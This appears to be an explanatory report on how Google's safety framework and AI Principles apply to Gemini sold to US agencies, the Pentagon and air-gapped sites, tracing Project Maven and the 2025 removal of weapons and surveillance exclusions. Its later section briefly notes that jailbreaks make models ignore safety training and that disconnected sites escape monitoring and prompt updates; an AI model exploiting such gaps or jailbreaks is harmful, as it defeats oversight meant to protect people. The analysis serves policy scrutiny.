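# Gemini for governments, defense and air-gapped data centers: how Google's safety rules apply

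## How Gemini reaches a government customer

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google develops and sells. The models take in text, images, audio or video and produce text, code or commands to other software. The public knows Gemini mainly as a chatbot and as part of Google Search, but governments buy it too. US civilian agencies use it through Google's commercial cloud. The Pentagon uses it on unclassified and classified networks. Some customers run it in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to the internet or to Google's network.

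Google has published two documents that bear on all of these deployments, the Frontier Safety Framework and the AI Principles. How much either one can achieve depends partly on who holds the model in each deployment and whether anyone at Google can see what the customer does with it.

### Who builds, hosts and sells it

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains the models and tests them for dangerous abilities. It publishes short summaries of how it designed and evaluated each model, and its *Model cards* include one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, hosts the finished models and gives customers access to them. For instance, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* lists the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a Google Cloud product, as one way to access that model.

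Google Public Sector signs the contracts with US government bodies. In *Introducing Google Public Sector*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian (2022), described it as a subsidiary of Google LLC with a separate board of directors and its own staff for sales, support, compliance and security operations. Its customers are federal, state and local governments and educational institutions. Kurian expected the board to relay what those customers need, and promised that the subsidiary would follow Google's existing principles.

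So the people who judge how dangerous a model is are mostly not the people who sign the contract or run the machines. Google Cloud also hosts models that other companies trained. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed on September 24, 2026, covers the package of models, search, agents and cloud services that Google sells to US public agencies. Its list of built-in models includes more than a dozen versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, a rival of Google.

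### Weights, training and filters

A trained model is in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialized chips, which compute an answer from the weights and the user's input. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without asking Google, and can also train it further, including to undo its safety training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason to guard weights closely, since their release or unauthorized modification may let someone remove the safeguards and use any dangerous ability the model has.

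Most customers never hold the model's weights. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt over a network to the machine that holds the weights, which returns an answer the same way. That machine can be in a distant Google data center or in a locked room down the hall from the customer. An outsider who knows that a contract is for "API access" therefore knows how the customer will use the model, but not who owns the building where it runs.

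Google protects against misuse in several layers. Safety training adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help in making a nerve agent. Filters are separate programs that inspect the prompt before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and block what they recognize as harmful. Google Cloud's safety documentation describes the default setup as a Gemini model with filters that the customer cannot configure. Staff or software also monitor usage records for signs of abuse and suspend the accounts responsible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for model training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, and monitoring and account enforcement after launch.

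Not all of the safety layers remain when Gemini runs on someone else's machines. A copy on a disconnected server keeps its safety training, because that is part of the weights. It has a filter only if somebody installs one next to it and leaves it running. Google cannot monitor use unless the operator gives Google staff the logs, which record what users asked and what the model answered.

### Accreditation and classification

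US agencies can't put their data on just any cloud service. Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets common security standards for cloud services. FedRAMP High is the strictest standard for unclassified data. According to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, Gemini for Government has an authorization at that level and another at a low level under FedRAMP 20x, a newer version of the program. FedRAMP covers the security of the service, including encryption, access rights and incident handling, so an authorization doesn't show whether the model will help with a cyberattack.

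The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels (IL), which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) administers. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* lists four of them:

- IL2 is for public or non-critical information.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still restricts.
- IL5 is for the more sensitive part of that information and for unclassified national security systems.
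- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

There is no level 1 because data that needs no protection does not need a level, and no level 3 because DISA merged it into level 4. For IL6, assessors start with a FedRAMP High authorization and add the Pentagon's own controls, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

The scale does not cover Top Secret. DISA's security guide once had a section on cloud services for information above Secret, but the agency deleted it to avoid confusion, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. A supplier needs a separate accreditation for Top Secret work, and Google lists its own separately.

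Up to IL5, Google serves government customers from the same data centers as its commercial customers. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes how software separates the customer's data by keeping it in the United States, encrypting it, and restricting technical support to US-based staff whom the government has vetted for that level. At IL6, every site holding the data must have dedicated infrastructure for classified information, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* by Coalfire, the firm that assesses Google's cloud for FedRAMP. The site need not belong to the Pentagon. In the same revision that dropped Top Secret, DISA added a section on IL6 services located off the Pentagon's premises.

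Accreditation also proceeds feature by feature, which can leave customers with different protections. Model Armor is a Google filter that screens what goes into and comes out of a model. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in a catalog of AI agents, lists it among the product's safety measures. Google Cloud has authorization for Model Armor at FedRAMP High, but DISA is still reviewing it at IL4, so Google instructs IL4 customers to turn it off. A military office that follows the security rules therefore has one filter fewer than a civilian agency, because of the filter's accreditation status rather than how risky the use is. The loss may be small, since the model's safety training is unaffected and Model Armor is not Google's only filter.

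### Three hosting arrangements

Gemini for Government runs in Google's accredited government cloud. Google Cloud calls it a multi-tenant public cloud offering, meaning many customers share the same machines while software keeps their data apart. Google holds the weights and runs everything. Some Google staff may have routine access to customer data, since the IL4 and IL5 controls include rules for staff with such access. Customers have some ways to limit this access, and Google advises them to check whether encryption can give them sole control over it.

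Classified networks are harder to describe because little of the contract text is public. In May 2025, Leigh Palmer, a vice president at Google Public Sector, announced in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level 6* (2025) that Gemini models were available at IL6 and at Top Secret on Google Distributed Cloud, the hardware and software with which Google runs cloud services outside its normal data centers. Accreditation does not by itself give Google a contract for classified work, but eleven months later Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google had amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified use, including API access. In a public statement that appears in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google refers to "API access to our commercial models, including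 on Google infrastructure". The word "including" suggests that some of the machines may belong to another cleared operator, although the statement names none.

Finally, a customer can have an air-gapped GDC installation on its own premises. The model weights are then in the customer's building, and no network connection sends data back to Google.

| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who operates the machines | Who could read the logs |
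|---|---|---|---|
| Google's accredited government cloud | Google's data centers | Google | The agency, and Google staff with approved access |
| Classified network, through an API | Dedicated machines of Google or another cleared operator | Google or that operator | The Pentagon, and the operator's cleared staff if the contract allows it (terms unpublished) |
| Air-gapped GDC on the customer's premises | Hardware in the customer's building | The customer, or a contractor it lets in | The customer, and anyone it lets in |

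The last column shows what each arrangement makes possible. It isn't evidence that anyone at Google reads a given customer's logs, and it is partly inference. Palmer, for example, describes where the classified systems can run but doesn't say who may look at the records of their use.

A classified system need not be air-gapped, and Google may still be able to see how a customer uses a system that is. "Classified" is a legal status of information that determines which people may see it, while "air-gapped" describes a network. Whether Google can see a customer's use depends on whether any Google employee or system has access to the prompts and answers, by whatever route.

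According to Palmer's announcement, GDC for Secret work can run in data centers that Google manages, or in what the military calls forward locations, close to operations. In a Google-managed center, Google employees with security clearances may maintain the machines. They might see signs of misuse but not be allowed to describe them to colleagues at Google DeepMind who lack a clearance. Google's safety researchers would then have no view of the system, even though others at the company had some.

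A system can also be air-gapped without holding classified data. A hospital or factory, for example, might disconnect its servers just to protect them from hackers. Palmer describes a portable GDC appliance in a rugged case that can stay disconnected indefinitely, for jobs such as translation in the field. Its listed AI tools are speech recognition, translation and text recognition, not Gemini. Google may see almost nothing of what even a connected customer does with unclassified data if the contract forbids Google to keep or inspect the customer's prompts.

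### The two documents

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* dates the first version to May 17, 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, to April 17, 2026, ten days before Google signed the amendment on classified use. The Framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google takes no action to reduce it. Google defines these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. The protocols for misuse apply to "external deployments", which Google defines as releases to entities outside the company. That includes governments, and the definition has no exception for classified or disconnected customers. However, several of Google's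 example safeguards, such as monitoring and account moderation, depend on someone observing how the model is used. This raises the question of what the Framework requires of Google when it cannot see how a customer uses the model.

The AI Principles are broader than the Framework. They cover how Google will develop and use AI in general, and Google's *Our AI Principles* describes them as informing the Framework. A model can help a military customer choose targets or sift through intercepted messages without coming near a Critical Capability Level, so such uses fall under the Principles. In the 2018 version, Google named four kinds of application that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that list in February 2025 and left general commitments, such as appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human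 rights. These deployments therefore also raise the question of whether those commitments still rule out any particular government use, and who at Google would decide.

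## From Project Maven to the revised AI Principles, 2018 to February 2025

The list of excluded applications that Google dropped in February 2025 grew out of a dispute over a Pentagon contract to help analyze drone video. Thousands of employees objected, and Google decided to let the contract lapse and to write down what it would and would not do with AI.

### Project Maven

By 2017 the Pentagon was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), an April memo from Deputy Secretary Bob Work, created a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its first task was to apply software to drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would detect and classify objects in the video and alert an analyst. If that succeeded, Work wanted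 the team to put similar tools into other areas of defense intelligence.

The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports remarks that Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, made about the plan at a technology conference. He wanted the software to recognize 38 classes of objects at first, and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. Cukor said AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon", but also that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". The same software could therefore be seen as a labor-saving tool or as part of a weapon system, and Google and its employees soon disagreed over much the same question.

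Google won its 18-month Maven contract in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the deal by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Many Google employees learned of Maven in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. In an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" (printed in IT-Online, 2018). They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

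In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) put the signatures above 4,000 by early June. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. Some of the employees who resigned thought humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work, and some thought Google should do no military work. They also complained that executives had become less open about controversial deals. Google had promised staff an update on an ethics policy for machine learning within weeks, but they were still waiting months later.

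Google replied that the software flagged images for a person to review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. The company also said it was supplying only open-source software, which anyone can use. If so, the military could have kept the technology and continued the work even if Google had canceled the contract.

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on contract. This was less than employees had asked for. Google did not cancel the contract early and, according to The Intercept's sources, did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts.

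The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over Google's work on Maven. That company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor, but he named neither the vendor nor the tasks, so outsiders had little means of judging the review.

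### What the 2018 Principles ruled out

Google published its first AI Principles on June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, in a blog post by Pichai. He called them "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. The post began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Then came four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

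- Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add safety constraints.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
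- Technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The list was less absolute than its heading, "AI applications we will not pursue", suggests. The item on overall harm required weighing benefits against risks. The item on surveillance allowed any surveillance within international norms, which Google didn't name. The item on weapons came closest to a flat ban, but someone still had to decide whether it covered technology that helps people use a weapon but isn't one itself.

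Maven was such a case. Software that finds a truck in a drone video does not itself injure anyone, and an analyst checks the result before anyone acts on it. But if the next step is an air strike on the truck, one can argue that the software directly facilitates injury. Google had already decided to leave Maven, so it could publish the Principles without settling the question.

Pichai said Google would continue military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a separate post the same day, Greene added productivity tools and other cloud projects. She ruled out AI for "weaponized systems", but acknowledged that Google "can not control all downstream uses" of its technology.

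Pichai said that for technologies with many uses, Google would weigh several factors, including the technology's main purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, and how large its impact would be. Google would also consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building a custom system. Presumably an agency that bought the same product as everyone else would face an easier review than one that wanted a custom targeting system. That distinction later became more important because Gemini is a general-purpose product.

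There is some evidence that Google gave up business because of the Principles. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* gives the example of general-purpose facial recognition, a surveillance technology that Google decided in 2018 not to offer to outside developers despite the commercial opportunity. This is Google's own account, but outsiders could see whether the product was on sale.

### The return to defense contracts

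In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), a Pentagon cloud contract that could have lasted ten years. In a statement included in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit the AI Principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

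The Pentagon later scrapped JEDI and planned a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), with several suppliers instead of one. Kurian, who by then ran Google Cloud, announced in November 2021 that Google would bid if the Pentagon invited it. According to Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021), he said Google could now meet the security requirements. He also thought the new structure solved the problem with the Principles. JEDI's single winner would have faced some projects that conflicted with them, but a JWCC supplier could decline to bid on individual task orders, the separate jobs the Pentagon issues under the main contract.

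In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, to provide its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* (PBS, 2022) described a network for unclassified, secret and top-secret data.

Kurian's solution works only if Google knows what each job is for. A reviewer can assess an order for software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, but may not be able to tell what an order for computing power will be used for.

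Some of Google's defense work under the 2018 Principles clearly had little to do with weapons. In a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Google described a system that looks for rust in aerial pictures of Navy ships and alerts an analyst, who can schedule a repair. Other projects used AI to detect cancer in medical images and to help build training simulations.

Meanwhile, Google's competitors were moving closer to combat and intelligence work. In late 2024, OpenAI agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, and Anthropic partnered with the defense contractor Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Tiku and De Vynck wrote in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that Google's restrictions had made it an outlier among the leading AI developers.

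### The 2018 and 2025 texts compared

Google's list of four exclusions was still online on January 30, 2025. On February 4 the company replaced the whole document with a shorter one under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google left Pichai's 2018 post online, but Gizmodo noticed that it had added a note at the top directing readers to the new version.

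The table sets the 2018 clauses beside the corresponding parts of Google's *AI Principles*, the 2025 text.

| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them, or other technology mainly for causing or directly facilitating injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
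| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technology whose purpose conflicts with them | Google will use oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
| Benefits and risks | Google will proceed where it believes that likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Google will develop and deploy AI where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
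| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Testing and monitoring | Safety testing, with monitoring after deployment "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" design, testing, monitoring and safeguards against unintended or harmful outcomes |
| Technology with many uses | Google will weigh purpose, uniqueness, scale and its own role | No list of factors |

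The 2018 and 2025 versions of Google's AI Principles weigh benefits against risks in almost the same way. The 2018 version also had a list of exclusions, which ruled out some requests however large their benefits were. Google removed that list from the Principles in February 2025, so decisions under them now depend mostly on weighing benefits against risks.

The AI Principles still mention international law and human rights, but no longer use them to define a kind of technology that Google will refuse. Google's oversight and due diligence should now "align with" them, alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility". Google didn't rank these three aims, so a reviewer has no rule for deciding between them if, for example, an intelligence agency's goals conflict with somebody's human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating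 From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That slightly overstates the problem, since an employee could still cite the clause against a project, but the clause is much weaker than a refusal.

The new wording on oversight is also hard to test. ConductAtlas' *Human Oversight and Feedback Mechanisms* (2026), a record from a policy-monitoring service, notes that Google doesn't specify how often oversight happens, what it covers or whether the people who do it are independent. The service last checked the clause in July 2026 and found no change.

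The 2025 text is arguably stricter than the old one on monitoring. Pichai had promised monitoring only "in appropriate cases", and Google dropped that qualification. Read literally, the new promise covers customers whose use Google cannot see. Google may not have intended this, since it made the promise in a general list of good practices and did not mention disconnected or classified systems.

### The reasons Google gave

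Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, explained the revision in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post published the same day. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. According to Tiku and De Vynck, he said a year later that the terms of the sale barred any military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology.

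Manyika and Hassabis began by saying that since 2018 AI had grown from a research specialty into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used and countless organizations built products on. Governments and standards bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had meanwhile published their own frameworks, so companies could increasingly rely on common standards.

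Their other reason was political. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They said companies and governments with those values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

The post doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, so readers have to infer how these reasons justify removing the two bans. Tiku and De Vynck asked Google about its policies on both, but a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and referred them to the post.

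Manyika and Hassabis made some commitments that are firmer than those in the Principles. They wrote that Google's work would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which is stronger than "align with". They promised to assess the benefits and risks of specific work, and to consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. That brings back one of the 2018 factors, though in a blog post rather than in the Principles. They also pointed out that Google's terms of use still prohibit some uses, such as illegal ones.

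In the same post, Google announced version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. It added recommendations on where Google most needs to guard against theft of model weights, a procedure for preventing misuse of critical capabilities, and an approach to the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Google gave more detail on catastrophic risks the same day it removed its limits on weapons and surveillance. But the Framework did not replace those limits, because a model can help with surveillance or targeting without reaching a Critical Capability Level.

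### An example: ranking surveillance targets

Suppose an intelligence agency has files on 5,000 people and asks Google to let it use Gemini to rank those people by how closely agents should watch them. Google has not published a decision on such a request, so the answers here are based on the wording of the two texts.

Under the 2018 Principles, a reviewer would start with the exclusions. The surveillance clause covered technology that gathers or uses information, so it would apply even though the agency had collected the files itself. The reviewer would then need to know who the 5,000 people were. If they were suspects and a court had approved monitoring each one, the surveillance would probably be within international norms. Google would still weigh benefits against risks case by case, and could say yes. If the agency had picked journalists and opposition politicians for their views, Google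 would say no, regardless of how much the agency expected to gain or what safeguards it offered.

Under the 2025 Principles, Google reviews both requests case by case. The result for the court-approved list would probably be about the same as before. A reviewer could still refuse the request involving the journalists on human rights grounds, and should. However, the agency could now offer to have an analyst check every ranking and argue that this reduced the risk enough. Google would have to weigh that argument, whereas before it could have refused under the exclusion without considering it.

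If the agency also planned to pass the top names to a unit that carries out air strikes, the 2018 weapons clause would become relevant. Whether it prohibited this use would depend on whether ranking people for a strike "directly" facilitates injury. Most people would probably agree that it does, but the agency could reply that Gemini's principal purpose is general office work. Under the 2025 text, the request would again go to review. Neither version automatically permits any of these requests.

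All of this assumes that somebody asks Google. An agency that already has access to a general-purpose model can paste in the files and type the request itself. Google reviews the contract, perhaps for "document analysis", and may never learn about the ranking. A ban would still apply, but Google would have trouble enforcing it unless it had access to the agency's logs or the agency had to report its uses.

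### The case for the change

Google's 2018 exclusions suited products with a single use. A reviewer can identify the purpose of a drone-video classifier, but the same Gemini model drafts emails, writes code and summarizes intelligence reports, so it has no principal purpose as the weapons clause uses the term. Google could have concluded that the clause never applied to Gemini, which would have made the clause useless, or that it applied to each customer's use, which Google often cannot see. The old wording needed revision under either reading.

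Flat bans can also exclude uses that reduce harm. A model that helps an analyst tell a hospital from an arms depot is part of choosing targets, but it may save the people in the hospital. A ban on AI that directly facilitates injury could rule out such a model, while a balancing test lets a reviewer consider the lives saved.

Another argument for the update is that if armies are going to use AI regardless, a democratic country whose best laboratories refuse to help will have worse systems or less careful suppliers. Project Maven gives this some support, because another company took over when Google left. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that the update made sense as a reflection of "the new reality". He said AI was increasingly important to the US military and that the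 government had worked with technology companies on using it responsibly.

### The case against it

The main loss is a ban that outsiders could check. If a journalist had obtained a Google contract to build a targeting system in 2019, readers could have compared it with the weapons clause and accused Google of breaking its word. To show that Google has misapplied a balancing test, they would need to know which benefits and risks it considered and how it weighed them, and Google keeps such assessments internal. Senator Ed Markey made a related complaint in a letter to Pichai (Senator Markey's office, 2025), writing that the new text lacked any guidelines on the types of technology Google would or would not develop.

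Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) pointed out that Google workers could at least cite the old Principles when they objected to a project. The organization concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, because a company can abandon them whenever it likes.

The old list gave critics something to hold Google to, even where it was vague, and its clearest part, on weapons, was fairly specific. But its effect is easy to exaggerate. Human Rights Watch itself said it was unclear how far Google had followed the list. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California at San Diego, was harsher, telling Tiku and De Vynck of the "emptiness of Google's promises". She said the 2018 text had also promised respect for international law and human rights, limits that the US government had "routinely" broken. Terms such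 as "internationally accepted norms" also left Google a lot of room.

The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology justifies rewriting the weapons clause, but it is a poor reason to delete it. Google could have banned certain uses instead of products, for example by forbidding customers to use Gemini to select people for attack without human approval. It already bans some uses in its terms of service, as Manyika and Hassabis mentioned in the same post. Such a rule would be hard to enforce on a disconnected system, but customers, employees and the public would know where the limit was.

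Only the argument about democracies remains to justify removing the limits altogether. It depends on trusting democratic governments to use AI within the law and on the law being strict enough. Manyika and Hassabis wrote about democracies in their blog post, but the argument doesn't appear in the 2025 Principles, which have no clause reserving military or intelligence work for democratic customers.

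The revision also left employees in a weaker position than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company had cracked down on internal communication after Maven, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. She said layoffs across the industry had further reduced workers' leverage. When employees protested against the April 2026 agreement on classified work, they had fewer ways to organize and could no longer cite a ban on weapons in the Principles.

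## Gemini inside air-gapped data centers, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, the US government cleared Google to host Top Secret data, ten months before the company removed the list of exclusions from its AI Principles. Palmer announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that intelligence agencies could use GDC Hosted, now called GDC air-gapped, for Secret and Top Secret work, and that the Pentagon could use it for Top Secret work.

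The AI tools on Palmer's list were text recognition, translation, speech-to-text, and software that agencies could use to build their own models. Gemini was not among them.

### How Gemini got there

Google designed Gemini for its own data centers and its own chips, called TPUs. Dave Driggers, the head of a company that now resells Gemini, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that customers who want a private copy on that equipment have to pay for a very large installation. A disconnected server must also hold the model's weights, which Google does not release for Gemini. Google at first avoided both problems by offering other models. Google Cloud's *Run AI anywhere with Google Distributed Cloud innovations* lists Gemma and Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

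On April 9, 2025, Shirodkar (2025), the Google vice president in charge of GDC, announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises* that Gemini was coming to GDC too. Google had worked with the chipmaker Nvidia to run Gemini on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which customers could buy from Google or from their usual suppliers. A public preview would start in the third quarter, but Shirodkar noted that Gemini was already available to customers of the air-gapped product.

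That explains how Palmer could announce in May 2025 that GDC had IL6 authorization and already offered Gemini. Google didn't declare the air-gapped version generally available until August 27, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Some classified customers could therefore have had Gemini for three months or more before its official release, though Palmer named no agency that was using it.

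General availability changes the legal terms more than the technology. Under Google's standard terms for the air-gapped product, preview software comes "as is", Google can withdraw it without notice, and customers shouldn't use it for personal or regulated data unless Google says otherwise. Government contracts can replace these terms.

In April 2026 Driggers' company, Cirrascale, which rents out computers for AI, began to offer a preview of Gemini on smaller hardware, a single server with eight Nvidia chips. General availability was planned for June or July. By then Agent Search, Google's product for searching an organization's own documents, was also on the list of GDC services with IL6 authorization. In November 2026 Google announced search tools for classified environments.

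### Racks, single servers and a rugged case

Google sells GDC in two main versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped version as running on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software over a network link.

Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about who maintains the hardware for the connected version. *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for buying and maintaining it, but *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the same hardware "Google-managed".

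The rugged appliance is a smaller air-gapped product for use in the field. Google Cloud describes it as three computers that serve one customer organization, whereas a full data center installation can serve several. Palmer's list of the appliance's AI tools doesn't include Gemini, so a report that troops used Google's AI on an appliance, in an exercise such as the Air Force's Mobility Guardian 2025, would not show that they used Gemini.

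Cirrascale offers its server both connected and air-gapped, but the server doesn't fully match either version. Dell makes it, and Driggers told VentureBeat that either Cirrascale or the customer owns it. He called the arrangement "completely outside of Google".

| Product | Hardware | Link to Google | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDC connected | The customer's Google-certified servers | Yes | In preview since September 2025 |
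| GDC air-gapped | Racks supplied by Google | None | Generally available since August 2025 |
| GDC air-gapped appliance | Three computers in a rugged case | None needed | Not on Palmer's list of its tools |
| Cirrascale's server | One Dell server with eight Nvidia chips | Optional | In preview from April 2026 |

Google has named few organizations that run Gemini this way. One is Samsung SDS, whose chief executive told Sambi that the company uses it in manufacturing to predict equipment failures and check quality. That is a civilian use, and it is unclear from the quotation whether the system is air-gapped.

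### Who operates the machines

A customer can have the hardware in its own building without running Gemini itself. Under Google Cloud's standard conditions, the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google provides the generative models on its AI platform only in a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer gets no license to the models, can use them only through an API, and may not download any part of them.

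This clause may not cover every disconnected copy of Gemini. It refers to one product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API, and Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash under a separate heading, "Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud". If the clause did cover every copy, Google or someone working for it would be involved in running each one. Google leaves the definition of "Google-Operated Solution" to the customer's own agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires Google employees on site or allows a contractor.

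Palmer's May 2025 announcement describes the isolated platform as "physically located and managed by Google", but also promises that agencies can host, control and manage their own infrastructure. Both are probably true, with Google's cleared staff maintaining the platform and the agency controlling its own programs, users and data on top of it.

Partners can also be operators. Google Cloud's main product page, *Google Distributed Cloud*, describes a program in which other companies deploy and run GDC for customers. Cirrascale sells Gemini as a managed service, even to customers who buy the server outright. Dell also sells hardware for Gemini, but according to its *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025), Dell installs the machines and Google deploys all the software.

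The choice of operator matters most when a customer misuses the model. Google has told customers that it cannot shut down an air-gapped system remotely, according to *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026). Google presents this as an advantage for governments that worry about depending on a foreign supplier. In its own cloud, Google could cut off such a customer, but in an air-gapped data center it needs someone on site who is willing to do it. Google employees who operate the machines could presumably switch Gemini off, but if a partner or the customer operates them, Google can only ask the operator to do so.

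### How software and weights get in

Before an installation, Google surveys the site to check that it has enough space, power and cooling. A hardware company then ships the racks. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains how the software follows:

1. Someone downloads it from Google Cloud on a computer with internet access.
2. They copy it to a portable drive, such as an external hard disk, and carry the drive to the disconnected site.
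3. They load the files onto the hardware there and calculate a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents. If the code differs from the expected one, someone has altered the file or it was damaged on the way.

These instructions cover GDC software as a whole. Google Cloud doesn't specify there whether Gemini's weights arrive on the same drive as the rest of the software or Google staff bring them separately.

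Driggers told VentureBeat that Cirrascale's server keeps Gemini's weights only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The server also uses confidential computing, a hardware protection meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading the weights. Driggers said the server connects briefly to Google over a private line to receive a new version of Gemini. For customers who can never allow that connection, Cirrascale wipes the server and replaces it with one that has the new model.

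If the model is gone whenever the power fails, a server that never connects to anything must get its weights back from somewhere, and Driggers did not say in the interview where. There may be an encrypted copy on site, or the customer may have to wait for a delivery. The answer affects how reliable the system is in the field and how many copies of the weights exist outside Google.

Customers who don't buy the Google-operated version must install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice. But Google publishes no deadline for installations it operates, and its terms require it to operate any installation that runs the models on its AI platform. How often a classified site gets a new version of Gemini probably depends on its contract and on how long the operator takes to have new software approved.

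Slow updates make disconnected sites less safe. People regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In its own cloud, Google can respond with a new filter or a retrained model that reaches every customer at once. A disconnected site stays vulnerable until somebody delivers the update, and an employee who has read about the jailbreak at home can use it at work.

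### Which Gemini, and how old

Google says the platform supported Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro when it became generally available in August 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* dates the Flash model's public release to June 17, so disconnected customers got it about ten weeks later, a short delay for government software.

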